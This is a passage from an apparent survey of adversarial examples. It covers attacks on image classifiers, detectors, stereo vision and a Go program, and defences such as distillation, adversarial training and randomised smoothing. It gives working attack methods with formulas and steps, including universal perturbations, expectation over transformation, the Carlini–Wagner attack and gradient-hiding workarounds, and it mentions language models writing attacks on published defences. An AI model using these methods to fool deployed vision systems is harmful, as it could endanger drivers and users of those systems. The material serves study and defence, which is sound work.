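Kantchelian and colleagues trained seven models to tell handwritten 2s from 6s. One was a set of 1,000 boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, and another was a random forest of 80 trees. Both were about as accurate as the neural network and the RBF SVM, with error rates of 0.25% or less. But the two tree ensembles were consistently the easiest to evade on 100 test digits, whether the researchers measured the number of pixels altered, the total change, its straight-line length or the largest change to any one pixel. The RBF SVM seemed the hardest.

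The vulnerability of tree ensembles doesn't fit well with the claim that models are vulnerable because they are too linear, since a sum of step functions is highly nonlinear. Trees have a different weakness, which is that a small change can cross a threshold many of them share. If many trees test whether a certain pixel is brighter than 0.5, and its value is 0.51, then darkening it by 0.02 changes the result of all those tests.

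The researchers also trained boosted trees on more than 11 million adversarial examples, each with at most 28 altered pixels. The new model was the hardest of all to evade as measured by the number of pixels altered, but it was easier to evade than the original boosted trees by the other three measures.

### Weaker transfer on photographs

MNIST digits are simple, and attacks on them often made obvious changes. Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?*, repeated the transfer experiment with eight ImageNet networks and 10,000 photographs that all eight classified correctly. They scaled each attack's perturbation to the smallest size that fooled the original network. Few of these examples transferred, and those that did mostly fooled networks with similar architectures. Of the fast gradient sign examples made for the 16-layer VGG-16, 29.00% also fooled the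 19-layer VGG-19. Between two versions of GoogLeNet, the rates were 14.23% and 12.88%, depending on the direction of transfer. With two other attacks, the rate between different networks never exceeded 9.99%.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, got very different results by allowing larger changes. They tested five ImageNet networks on 100 photographs, with a typical change per pixel value of about 23 brightness levels out of 255, roughly fourteen times the average distortion that had fooled AlexNet in 2013. Between 61% and 95% of the examples made for one network fooled another. The two studies are largely consistent, since enlarged perturbations had also transferred much better than minimal ones on MNIST.

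Larger changes did not help with targeted attacks. When Liu and colleagues altered images to make one network give a particular wrong label, other networks gave that label at most 4% of the time. They did better by attacking four networks at once, maximising the average probability that the four gave to the wrong label. A fifth network, not used in the attack, then gave that label to between 11% and 46% of the images, depending on which network was left out. These changes were larger still, around 30 levels.

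They also sent their images to Clarifai, a commercial service whose training data and list of labels they didn't know. They judged that 76% of the targeted images made against four networks got irrelevant labels, and 18% got labels close to the target. One of the close matches was an image of a rose hip altered to pass for a stupa, a Buddhist monument, which Clarifai gave labels including "Buddha" and "temple".

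To explain why adversarial examples transfer, Goodfellow and colleagues had proposed that separately trained networks have similar gradients. On ImageNet, Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of different networks were almost at right angles, although the networks' decision boundaries lined up well in a two-dimensional slice around one photograph.

All of these networks were convolutional, which means they apply the same small filters across the whole image. Vision transformers, which became common after 2020, instead cut an image into patches and learn which patches to combine. Mahmood, Mahmood and van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, found that white-box attacks fooled transformers too, but that adversarial examples did not transfer readily between transformers and convolutional networks. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers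 More Robust Than CNNs?*, found that convolutional networks could match transformers against adversarial attacks when trained in the same way, which cast doubt on early reports that transformers were more robust.

### One perturbation for most images

So far each perturbation was for one particular image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single perturbation v that would fool a network on most images. If k(x) is the network's label for image x, then v must meet two conditions:

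- ‖v‖ ≤ ξ
- P(k(x + v) ≠ k(x)) ≥ 1 − δ

Here ξ is the budget, P is the probability for a randomly chosen natural image, and δ is the share of images on which the perturbation may fail. To find v, the researchers worked through a set of training photographs:

1. Start with v = 0.
2. Add v to the next photograph. If the label stays the same, find the smallest extra change that takes the photograph across the decision boundary.
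3. Add that extra change to v. If v now exceeds the budget, bring it back to the nearest perturbation within the budget.
4. Go through the photographs again until v fools the desired share of them.

Using 10,000 training photographs and changing brightness by at most 10 levels out of 255, they found such a perturbation for each of six ImageNet networks. On 50,000 photographs not used in the search, these changed between 77.8% and 93.7% of the labels, depending on the network. The perturbations look like faint, swirling textures, and people hardly notice them on a photograph. For GoogLeNet, a perturbation found with only 500 training photographs, an average of one for every two classes, changed the label of more than 30% of new images. Most of the altered images received one of a few "dominant" labels, which the researchers guess occupy large regions of image space.

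Universal perturbations also transfer between networks. The perturbation computed for VGG-19 changed the labels of at least 53% of images on each of the other five networks, and across all pairs of different networks the rate ranged from 39.2% to 74.0%. An attacker could add one ready-made pattern to any image and have a fair chance of changing the label an unknown network gives it.

Retraining helped only a little. The researchers trained one network further on images with universal perturbations added, then computed a new perturbation for it. The new perturbation still changed 76.2% of the labels, compared with 93.7% before retraining. Each network evidently has many such perturbations, since processing the photographs in a different order produced a nearly unrelated one.

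### Printed photographs and spectacle frames

In all of these experiments the attacker fed a digital file to the model. A camera adds blur, noise and colour shifts, which might easily erase a change of a few brightness levels. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, tested whether such changes would survive by printing altered photographs on an office printer, photographing the pages with a phone and feeding the results to Inception v3, a Google network trained on ImageNet.

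They compared three attacks. The first was the fast gradient sign method. The second, the basic iterative method, takes many small gradient sign steps and keeps the total change to each pixel value within the budget. The third works in the same way but steps towards the class that the network considers least likely. The table gives the network's accuracy with a budget of 16 levels out of 255, on 102 randomly chosen images per attack:

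| Attack | Original, photographed | Altered, as a file | Altered, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 79.8% | 36.3% | 36.4% |
| Basic iterative | 72.9% | 28.4% | 49.0% |
| Least likely class | 71.1% | 1.0% | 60.0% |

The attack that caused the most errors when the classifier was given the image files caused the fewest when it was given photographs of printed images. Kurakin and colleagues explain that the iterative methods rely on subtle patterns that printing and photographing tend to destroy, while the fast method makes a cruder change, pushing every pixel in one direction. They took no special measures to help the perturbations survive, but the phone always pointed almost straight at the page. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, notes that nobody had tested these prints under more extreme changes of view.

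Later work produced subtler changes that survived printing. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the experiment with budgets of 2 to 16 levels and found that printing destroyed ordinary gradient perturbations. When the attack instead calculated its loss from the network's outputs for the printed and photographed images, accuracy fell to zero in many cases.

An attack can also work through a camera if it changes fewer pixels by much more. Kurakin and colleagues contrast their attack with one by Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), who printed colourful patterns on spectacle frames so that a face recognition system mistook the wearer for someone else. The attacker could choose whom to impersonate, but each pair worked for only one wearer, facing the camera at a fixed angle in steady light.

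### Moving cameras and the expected loss

A car approaching a sign sees it from a different distance and angle in every frame. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that this makes physical attacks largely harmless. They attacked YOLO, a detector, which finds the objects in a scene and draws a labelled box around each. On printed stop signs photographed from half a metre, YOLO detected 65% of the unaltered signs and 29% of those altered by an iterative attack. From one and a half metres the figures were 28% and 27%, so the attack no longer made any difference. (The signs were small prints on A4 paper, and at that distance YOLO missed most of them anyway.)

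Lu and colleagues then fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO rarely mislabelled the altered signs. In one run it labelled a sign as a sports ball, but only in two frames. A car that took a majority vote over recent frames would have ignored the error. They concluded that adversarial examples might turn out to be "a curiosity with little practical impact" unless somebody could build ones that work from most viewpoints.

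Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, built such examples by including the change of viewpoint in the calculation. An ordinary targeted attack maximises the log-probability of the wrong label for one image. Theirs maximises the average over many random transformations t, such as rotations, changes of distance and changes of lighting:

E[log P(y_target | t(x′))] − λ E[d(t(x′), t(x))]

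E is the average over transformations. The second term penalises differences between the altered and original object as the camera would see them, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Averaging the logarithm favours changes that work across all the transformations. For example, one pattern might give the wrong label a probability of 0.99 from the front but 0.001 from each of two other angles, while another gives it 0.6 from all three. Their average log-probabilities are about −4.6 and −0.5, so the second scores much higher. In practice, the method, called expectation over transformation, draws a fresh sample of transformations at each gradient step.

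For solid objects, the attacker alters the colours on the surface. Once the pose and lighting are fixed, every pixel in the resulting picture is a weighted sum of surface colours plus a constant, so the gradient is easy to compute. Athalye and colleagues also allowed for camera noise and for the 3D printer getting colours slightly wrong. They printed a turtle that was meant to pass for a rifle and a baseball that was meant to pass for an espresso, both targets chosen at random. In 100 photographs of each from many viewpoints, Inception v3 gave these answers:

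| Object | Chosen wrong label | Another wrong label | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier labelled unaltered prints correctly every time. These results answer the question Lu and colleagues had asked, at least for classifiers. However, the change has to be larger to work across a wider range of viewpoints.

### The stop-sign dispute

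Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, applied a similar idea to full-sized road signs. They averaged over real photographs of a sign from many distances and angles, and over simulated changes. A mask confined the perturbation to a few patches shaped to look like graffiti, and a penalty discouraged colours that a printer can't reproduce. The resulting black and white stickers made a classifier label a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign in all of the laboratory images and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car.

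Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) replied in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. They ran the same pictures and videos through YOLO and Faster R-CNN, another standard detector, and both recognised the altered signs about as well as real ones. Eykholt and colleagues had fooled a classifier that received the sign already cropped and shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. Close cropping removes most of the effect of distance and angle. A car needs a detector, which has to find the sign in the scene. The boxes a detector draws around signs are never quite accurate, so the pattern would have to work in many positions within the box.

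The objection was fair, but the conclusion needed revising two months later. In December 2017, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) reported in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* that they had themselves fooled both detectors, with physical objects as well as digital images. The digital attacks needed large perturbations to work across whole video sequences. Eykholt and colleagues also extended their method to YOLO. Detectors can therefore be fooled, though it is harder than fooling classifiers and takes more obvious changes.

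*Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) combined stickers with universal perturbations to search for one sticker that works in the same position on every street sign. With such a sticker, an attacker would not need a separate design for each sign.

### Patches and stripes

There is little reason to keep a change small if it has to be visible anyway. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) dropped the requirement that the change be small and designed a round sticker that makes a classifier ignore everything else in the picture. They pasted the sticker into random photographs at random positions, sizes and angles, and adjusted its colours to maximise the average log-probability of "toaster". In their demonstration, VGG-16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence, but labelled it "toaster" with 99% confidence when the sticker was beside the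 banana.

The sticker worked much better than a same-sized picture of a real toaster. Brown and colleagues think this is because the sticker is more prominent to the classifier than any real object. A training photograph may show several objects but has only one correct label, so the classifier learns to pick out the most prominent one. They therefore expected a detector, which labels each object separately, to report a toaster where the sticker is and still find the banana. The attacker needs no knowledge of the scene and could download and print the design. Against an unfamiliar phone app, however, the sticker worked only when it filled a large part of the picture.

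Researchers have also misled systems that judge distance rather than name objects. University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes an attack on stereo vision, which estimates distance from two cameras placed side by side. The system finds the same point in both images and measures how far it has shifted, which is more for nearer objects. Stripes or checks repeat, so the system may match the wrong ones. For example, if a point 10 metres away shifts by 20 pixels but the system matches it to a stripe 5 pixels further along, it calculates a shift of 25 pixels and a distance of 8 metres.

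The Florida team, led by Sara Rampazzi, projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. This made part of the vehicle seem closer than it was, enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. Both conventional algorithms and AI models had this weakness, across several sensors. Fences and other regularly spaced objects can cause the same error, so Rampazzi calls it a safety problem even without an attacker. The team developed defences that change how the system handles repeated patterns, instead of just training it on more of them.

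### Beating a superhuman Go program

In a board game, an attacker can steer play towards positions that the opposing program misjudges, but can't tamper with the program's input. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program purely to beat KataGo, a free Go program that plays far better than any human. The attacking program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, without playing good Go. Its most effective trick was to let KataGo surround a small group of stones with a ring, and then to surround the ring. KataGo didn't detect the danger until it was too late to save the ring. The trick also worked on other strong programs, and human experts learned to win with it without a computer's help.

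These fit the broader pattern of adversarial examples, because the program fails in positions where a competent player would see the danger. They aren't adversarial examples in the strict sense, since nobody made a small change to an existing position. They also show that the weakness occurs outside perception and in models that outperform people on ordinary inputs.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, tested three defences for KataGo. The first trained it on hand-made positions containing such rings, the second trained it against a succession of new attackers, and the third replaced its convolutional network with a vision transformer. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three versions, mostly with variations on the same trick. They succeeded even though Go should be a good place to defend a model,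 since the rules are fixed and KataGo is extremely strong and learned by playing against itself.

### What real attackers do

Researchers agree that physical attacks are possible but not on how much they matter. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, still call adversarial examples a huge risk for self-driving cars and describe the changes as imperceptible. But most physical attacks that work from many viewpoints make visible changes. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that attackers would bother to change a stop sign subtly when they could just cover it or knock it down. Self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because storms also knock them down.

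They argue more broadly that an attacker needs to keep a change invisible only if someone is looking and would object. Brown and colleagues similarly point out that many systems run without anyone checking each input, and that a person who notices their sticker may take it for art. Defending a model against tiny changes therefore does little to stop an attacker who is free to make large ones.

Evidence about real attackers mostly supports this. The spammers of 2003 padded their messages without calculating which words would work best. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, reviewed evidence from companies that defend machine-learning systems and concluded that attackers generally rely on simple tactics. They also found that security teams had therefore given little priority to defences against the attacks in research papers. Attackers may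 keep to simple tactics partly because these still work. An attacker who can get a phishing page past a filter by blurring a logo has no reason to train a surrogate model, but might have a reason if the filter could recognise blurred logos.

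## Attempts to remove the weakness, 2014 to 2026

Most explanations of adversarial examples suggest a remedy. If overfitting causes them, training that reduces overfitting should help. If adversarial images are statistically unlike real ones, a detector should be able to catch them. A defence is therefore a rough test of the explanation behind it. Most defences failed, but the failures were easy to miss because a defence can stop every known attack without removing the network's errors.

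### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed a defence called defensive distillation, which trains a network on softened labels in the hope of removing the blind spots that overfitting might cause. It relies on a version of softmax with a temperature T:

softmax(z, T)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. The procedure is:

1. Train a network at a high temperature, such as 100.
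2. Use it to relabel the training images with probabilities, so that a digit might become "80% a 7, 20% a 1".
3. Train a second network of the same shape on these labels, at the same temperature.
4. Set the temperature to 1 and use the second network.

Defensive distillation cut the success rate of an existing attack from 95% to 0.5%. In July 2016, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that it also withstood the fast gradient sign method. The same month, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) reported that a slightly modified standard attack made distilled networks give a chosen wrong answer for 96.4% of MNIST digits, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average.

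The defence had worked by accident. During training, the softmax divides the logits by 100, so the network learns to make them about 100 times larger. Two logits that would have been 10 and 5 become 1,000 and 500. At temperature 1, the class with the lower logit then gets a probability of about 10⁻²¹⁷, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The gradient also rounds to zero, so an attack that follows it leaves the input unchanged. But multiplying every logit by 100 doesn't change which one is highest, so the decision boundary can stay where it was.

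Carlini and Wagner then designed a stronger attack, which became a standard test for defences. For a target class t, it solves

- minimise ‖δ‖ₚ + c·f(x + δ), subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ
- where f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ )

Z(x′) is the list of logits. If "cat" has a logit of 9 and the target "dog" has 6, then f is 3, and it falls to 0 when the two logits are equal. Setting κ to 5 makes the attack continue until "dog" leads by 5, which gives a confident error. The constant c balances the two terms, much as in the attack of Szegedy and colleagues, and the attack searches for the smallest c that works. The attack keeps each pixel between black and white by writing it as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and searching over w.

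Carlini and Wagner's attack avoids the rounding problem by working with logits. It succeeded on every image they tried against distilled networks, under the ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, though distillation increased the average ℓ2 perturbation for a random target class from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner found that adversarial examples that an undefended network misclassified with high confidence also fooled the distilled one, so an attacker did not need the distilled network's gradient.

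### Detecting altered images

Some researchers tried to detect and reject adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner tested ten such methods from seven papers. One method added an extra class for adversarial images and retrained the network to use it. On MNIST, it caught 98.5% of the examples made by an attacker who didn't know about the defence. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the retrained network directly, they succeeded every time, and the average ℓ2 distance between the adversarial and original images rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

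Another method used a separate network as the detector. An attacker has to fool both networks at once, so Carlini and Wagner combined them into a single function G with one extra class. For the N ordinary classes, G returns the classifier's logits. For the extra class it returns

G(x)_{N+1} = (D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z(x)ⱼ

where D(x) is the detector's score, positive when it flags the image. If the highest logit is 8 and D is 0.5, the extra class scores 12 and wins. If D is −0.5, it scores 4 and loses. Any image that G assigns to the target class therefore fools the classifier and gets past the detector. The attack again succeeded every time, at an average distance of 2.31.

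All ten detection methods failed against an attacker who knew how they worked. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. The detectors had relied on features that existing attacks happened to produce. This is fairly strong evidence that adversarial images need not differ from real ones in any easily measured way, since an attacker can search for examples without the features a detector looks for.

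### Hidden gradients

The failure of distillation was typical. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of them made the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the errors. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of these completely and one partly, while keeping to the limits the designers had set for attackers.

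A defence can hide the gradient by adding a step that has no usable slope, such as JPEG compression. The attacker can run this step normally when computing the network's answer, but treat it as leaving the image unchanged when computing the gradient. This approximation is good enough because these steps are designed to change the image very little. Other defences make random changes to the image or the network, so a gradient from one run is a poor guide to the next. The attacker can average the gradient over many runs, as Athalye's group had done to make its 3D-printed turtle work from many angles. A defence can also put the image through a long loop of calculations that makes the gradient shrink to nothing or explode. The attacker can then search only among images that the loop would leave unchanged, or ignore the loop when computing the gradient.

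The table compares what some of the designers reported with what was left after the new attacks:

| Defence | Images | Reported accuracy under attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Compressing or rebuilding the image | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
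| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

Two of these defences tested an explanation. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros (0.66 becomes 1111110000) to break the linearity that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed. On its own, it gave no measurable improvement over a standard network. This counts somewhat against the linear explanation, but not decisively, because the number of ones still rises with brightness and the network may add them up in much the same way.

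PixelDefend slightly changes each image to make it more probable before it is classified, on the assumption that adversarial images are less probable than real ones. Defense-GAN does something similar with a network trained to generate realistic images. Athalye and colleagues found altered images of digits that this network could produce and that the classifier still got wrong. Even a perfect version of Defense-GAN would leave such images unchanged. Their attack on the actual, imperfect version succeeded only 45% of the time.

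A designer can check a defence for signs of hidden gradients. An attack with full knowledge of the model (a white-box attack) should do better than one without it, and an attack with many steps should do better than one with a single step. With no limit on the size of the change, an attack should always succeed, since it could turn the whole picture grey. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training failed the first check, scoring 80% against its designers' white-box attack but only 67% against examples transferred from another model.

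Athalye and colleagues argued that every new defence needs an adaptive attack, one designed after the defence is final and with full knowledge of it. Lowd and Meek had made much the same point about spam filters in 2005. Designers took the advice, but often without success. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated thirteen more defences whose designers had tried adaptive attacks of their own. Tramèr and colleagues found no single strategy that worked on all thirteen, and concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

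That conclusion now looks too strong. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) had language models write attacks on published defences without human help. Against one defence from a self-study collection, Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut accuracy from 92.7% to 0.2%. Other defences held up better, including one whose accuracy started at 89.0% and which no model got below 62.9%. But these were the models available in early 2025, and their successors are much better at this kind of work.

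### Adversarial training

One defence that Athalye and colleagues could not break was adversarial training, in which the network trains on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues had used single gradient steps for this in 2014. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, found that with a large budget a network could learn to handle these particular examples while remaining defenceless against attacks with more steps. They restated the goal as a contest between two optimisers:

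min over θ of E[ max over δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here L is the loss and E the average over images x with labels y. The inner part finds the worst perturbation for each image, and the outer part finds the parameters for which even the worst perturbations do little harm. Nobody can solve the inner part exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent. For each batch of training images, the loop runs as follows:

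1. Move each image to a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
3. Change each pixel value by a fixed step in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. If any pixel value is now outside the budget, move it back to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.
6. Adjust the network's parameters to lower the loss on the resulting images, then go on to the next batch.

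On CIFAR-10, the attack took seven steps of 2 brightness levels each and could change a pixel value by at most 8 levels out of 255. A value that started at 100 could therefore end up anywhere between 92 and 108. If a step took it from 107 to 109, the projection would return it to 108. Apart from the random start, the attack is the basic iterative method of Kurakin and colleagues.

The trained network got these shares of test images right:

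| Attack on the trained network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| Fast gradient sign | 56.1% |
| Projected gradient descent, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| Projected gradient descent, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| 7 steps against a separately trained copy, then transferred | 64.2% |

Mądry and colleagues called this accuracy "far from satisfactory", but standard networks score close to zero under such attacks, and Athalye and colleagues still measured 47% a year later. On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.3, Mądry and colleagues kept accuracy above 89% under the strongest attack they tried.

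They also looked at why the approximation works as well as it does. For each of several images, they ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points. The attacks ended at widely separated perturbations, often nearly at right angles to each other, but with very similar losses. Each image apparently has many separate adversarial examples that are about equally bad, so an attack that finds one of them has come close to the worst that gradient-based attacks can find. A much worse perturbation could still exist that such attacks miss.

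The network's size also mattered. Small networks that could classify ordinary digits well gave the same answer for every image when they were trained against this attack. A boundary that stays some distance from every training image has to bend more than one that only separates the classes, so representing it takes a larger network.

These results show that the weakness depends heavily on training. The same kind of network, on the same pictures, can go from almost no robustness to a moderate amount. Adversarial training leaves both the high dimension and the near-linear units in place, so they can't be the whole explanation.

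### What adversarial training costs

Adversarial training lowered the accuracy of Mądry's network on ordinary images to 87.3%, from 95.2% with normal training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this drop for 186 robust models by comparing each with a normally trained model of the same or a similar design. The average drop was 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet under ℓ∞ budgets, and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. These are estimates because nobody had published a figure for the exact design in about half of the comparisons, so a related design was used. One proposed reason for the drop is that some patterns that help on ordinary images are easy for an attacker to reverse.

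The protection also weakens when attacks differ from those used in training. Accuracy on MNIST dropped sharply once perturbations slightly exceeded 0.3, the limit used in training. Athalye and colleagues noted that training on ℓ∞ examples gives only limited protection under other norms, though the MNIST network did resist fairly large ℓ2 changes. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field, cites a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths and found worst-case accuracy below random guessing. Adversarial training thus seems to teach a network to ignore one set of changes, whereas people cope with many kinds they have never practised on.

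### A guarantee from noise

Some researchers looked instead for defences with a mathematical guarantee, called a certificate, that holds against every attack within a given distance. Randomised smoothing was the first such method to work on full-sized ImageNet photographs. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the best possible guarantee for it in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

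The method takes any classifier and gives it many copies of the image, each with different random noise added. The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ for every pixel value. The smoothed classifier's answer is the class that the original classifier gives most often. If that class has probability p, and p is above one half, then no perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

radius = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the smoothed answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. With σ = 0.5, a class that wins on 90% of the noisy copies has a certified radius of 0.64, and one that wins on 99% has a radius of 1.16.

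The formula is easiest to understand for a flat decision boundary at distance R from the image. Only the component of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can push the image across, and that component has standard deviation σ. The share of noisy copies that stay on the correct side is therefore Φ(R/σ). Setting this equal to p and solving for R gives the formula. Cohen and colleagues proved that no other shape of boundary is worse for the defender. In the 90% example, after a perturbation of length 0.4, at least Φ(1.28 − 0.8), or about 68%, of the noisy copies are still classified correctly, so the right class remains the most common answer.

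The certificate also quantifies the gap between random and adversarial changes. On a photograph with 150,528 pixel values, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of about 194. The classifier must tolerate noise of that length to be guaranteed against adversarial changes of length 0.64.

On ImageNet, the certified accuracy, which counts only correct answers with a large enough radius, was 49% at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1 and 12% at 3. These classifiers' accuracy on unaltered photographs was 67%, 57% and 44%, respectively. A radius of 1 is small. It covers a change of 8 levels to each of 1,000 pixels, but less than one level per value if the change is spread over the whole photograph. Changing every value by 4 levels, the usual ℓ∞ budget on ImageNet, gives an ℓ2 norm of about 6. Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates it from random samples. The guarantee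 therefore holds only with a high probability, which the user chooses. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes certified radii as typically smaller than changes people can't see and notes the extra computation.

### The best scores

Defences had so often looked better than they were that researchers needed a common test. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, scores models with AutoAttack, which combines four attacks, some white-box and some black-box. *Auto-ART* reports that AutoAttack's creators re-evaluated more than 50 defended models and found that the robust accuracy of most was over 10 points lower than originally reported. RobustBench also accepts results from adaptive attacks, in case designers tune their models to withstand AutoAttack in particular.

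Bunzel listed the leading models as of July 2026:

| Images | Budget | Robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% |

All four use *MeanSparse* (2024), a method that modifies a network after adversarial training. The method calculates each internal signal's average over the training set, then replaces values close to that average with the average itself. This blocks small variations that an attacker could exploit. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so apparently either progress on this test has slowed or researchers have lost interest in it.

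Making everything larger might seem the obvious way forward. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on up to 100 million artificial images in the style of CIFAR-10. They then fitted formulas such as

L = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E

where L is the loss under attack, N the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The other letters are constants estimated from the results. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, but E remains. The formulas helped Bartoldson and colleagues choose a network that reached 73.71%, a record at the time. They also predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as their best model had needed.

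To find out where the remaining 10% came from, the researchers looked at the 2,629 test images on which the attack had fooled their best network. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, tried to classify them. The researchers judged 727 of the altered images invalid, meaning that too few of the four could recognise the original class with any confidence. For 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. Assuming that people would classify all the other test images correctly, average human accuracy under this attack would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

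By the usual definition, the invalid images aren't adversarial examples, because the correct label no longer applies. A budget of 8 levels sometimes changes what people see in a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, though researchers had assumed it wouldn't. Without the invalid images, the network's score rises to 79.49%. The human study was small and its raters weren't independent, so the close match with the predicted ceiling may be partly luck. Most of the network's errors were on images that people could still recognise, so invalid images explain only part of the gap.

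### New defences in 2025 and 2026

One recent defence combines a network's classifications of the same image at several resolutions. Other researchers reported cutting its accuracy to nearly zero. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) found that the attack code had accidentally exceeded the permitted limit on changes, altering one image by about 83 levels instead of 8. Against attacks within the limit, the defence kept some of its robustness. When such attacks succeeded against strong versions of the defence, the changes often looked meaningful to people, much as Bartoldson and colleagues had found.

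*Backdoor as Probe* (2026) protects CLIP, a model that matches images with text, by measuring an internal response that helps reveal altered images. Its robust accuracy on ImageNet was 39.6% against an attack that ignored this check, and 27.2% against one that was also designed to suppress the response. Without the defence, accuracy was 0.3%. The designers also tried an attack that put ten times as much weight on suppressing the response, but it was less effective, leaving accuracy at 34.7%. As in the 2017 tests of detectors, the apparent strength of the defence depends on how well the attacker balances fooling the model with avoiding detection.

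In November 2026, *DIGN* (2026) reported about 75.8% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 with a defence based on noise and filtering. That would slightly beat the RobustBench leader with a far smaller network. The designers also tested it with two additional adaptive attacks. One switched off the noise and ignored the filter when computing gradients, and accuracy was 75.81%. The other used no gradients and made up to 5,000 queries per image, and accuracy was 75.69%. An attacker who can see inside a model should normally do clearly better than one who can't, so the near-tie may mean that the gradient attack is missing adversarial examples. Many earlier defences with similar scores failed once outsiders attacked them, and this one still needs to be tested that way.

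## Sound and speech recognition, 2016 to 2026

By 2016 researchers knew a lot about adversarial examples for image classifiers, but they did not know how much of it applied to other models. A speech recogniser, for example, has to produce a whole sentence rather than a single label. Speech recognisers were also an obvious target for attackers, because phones and smart speakers carry out spoken commands from anyone within range.

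### From waveform to text

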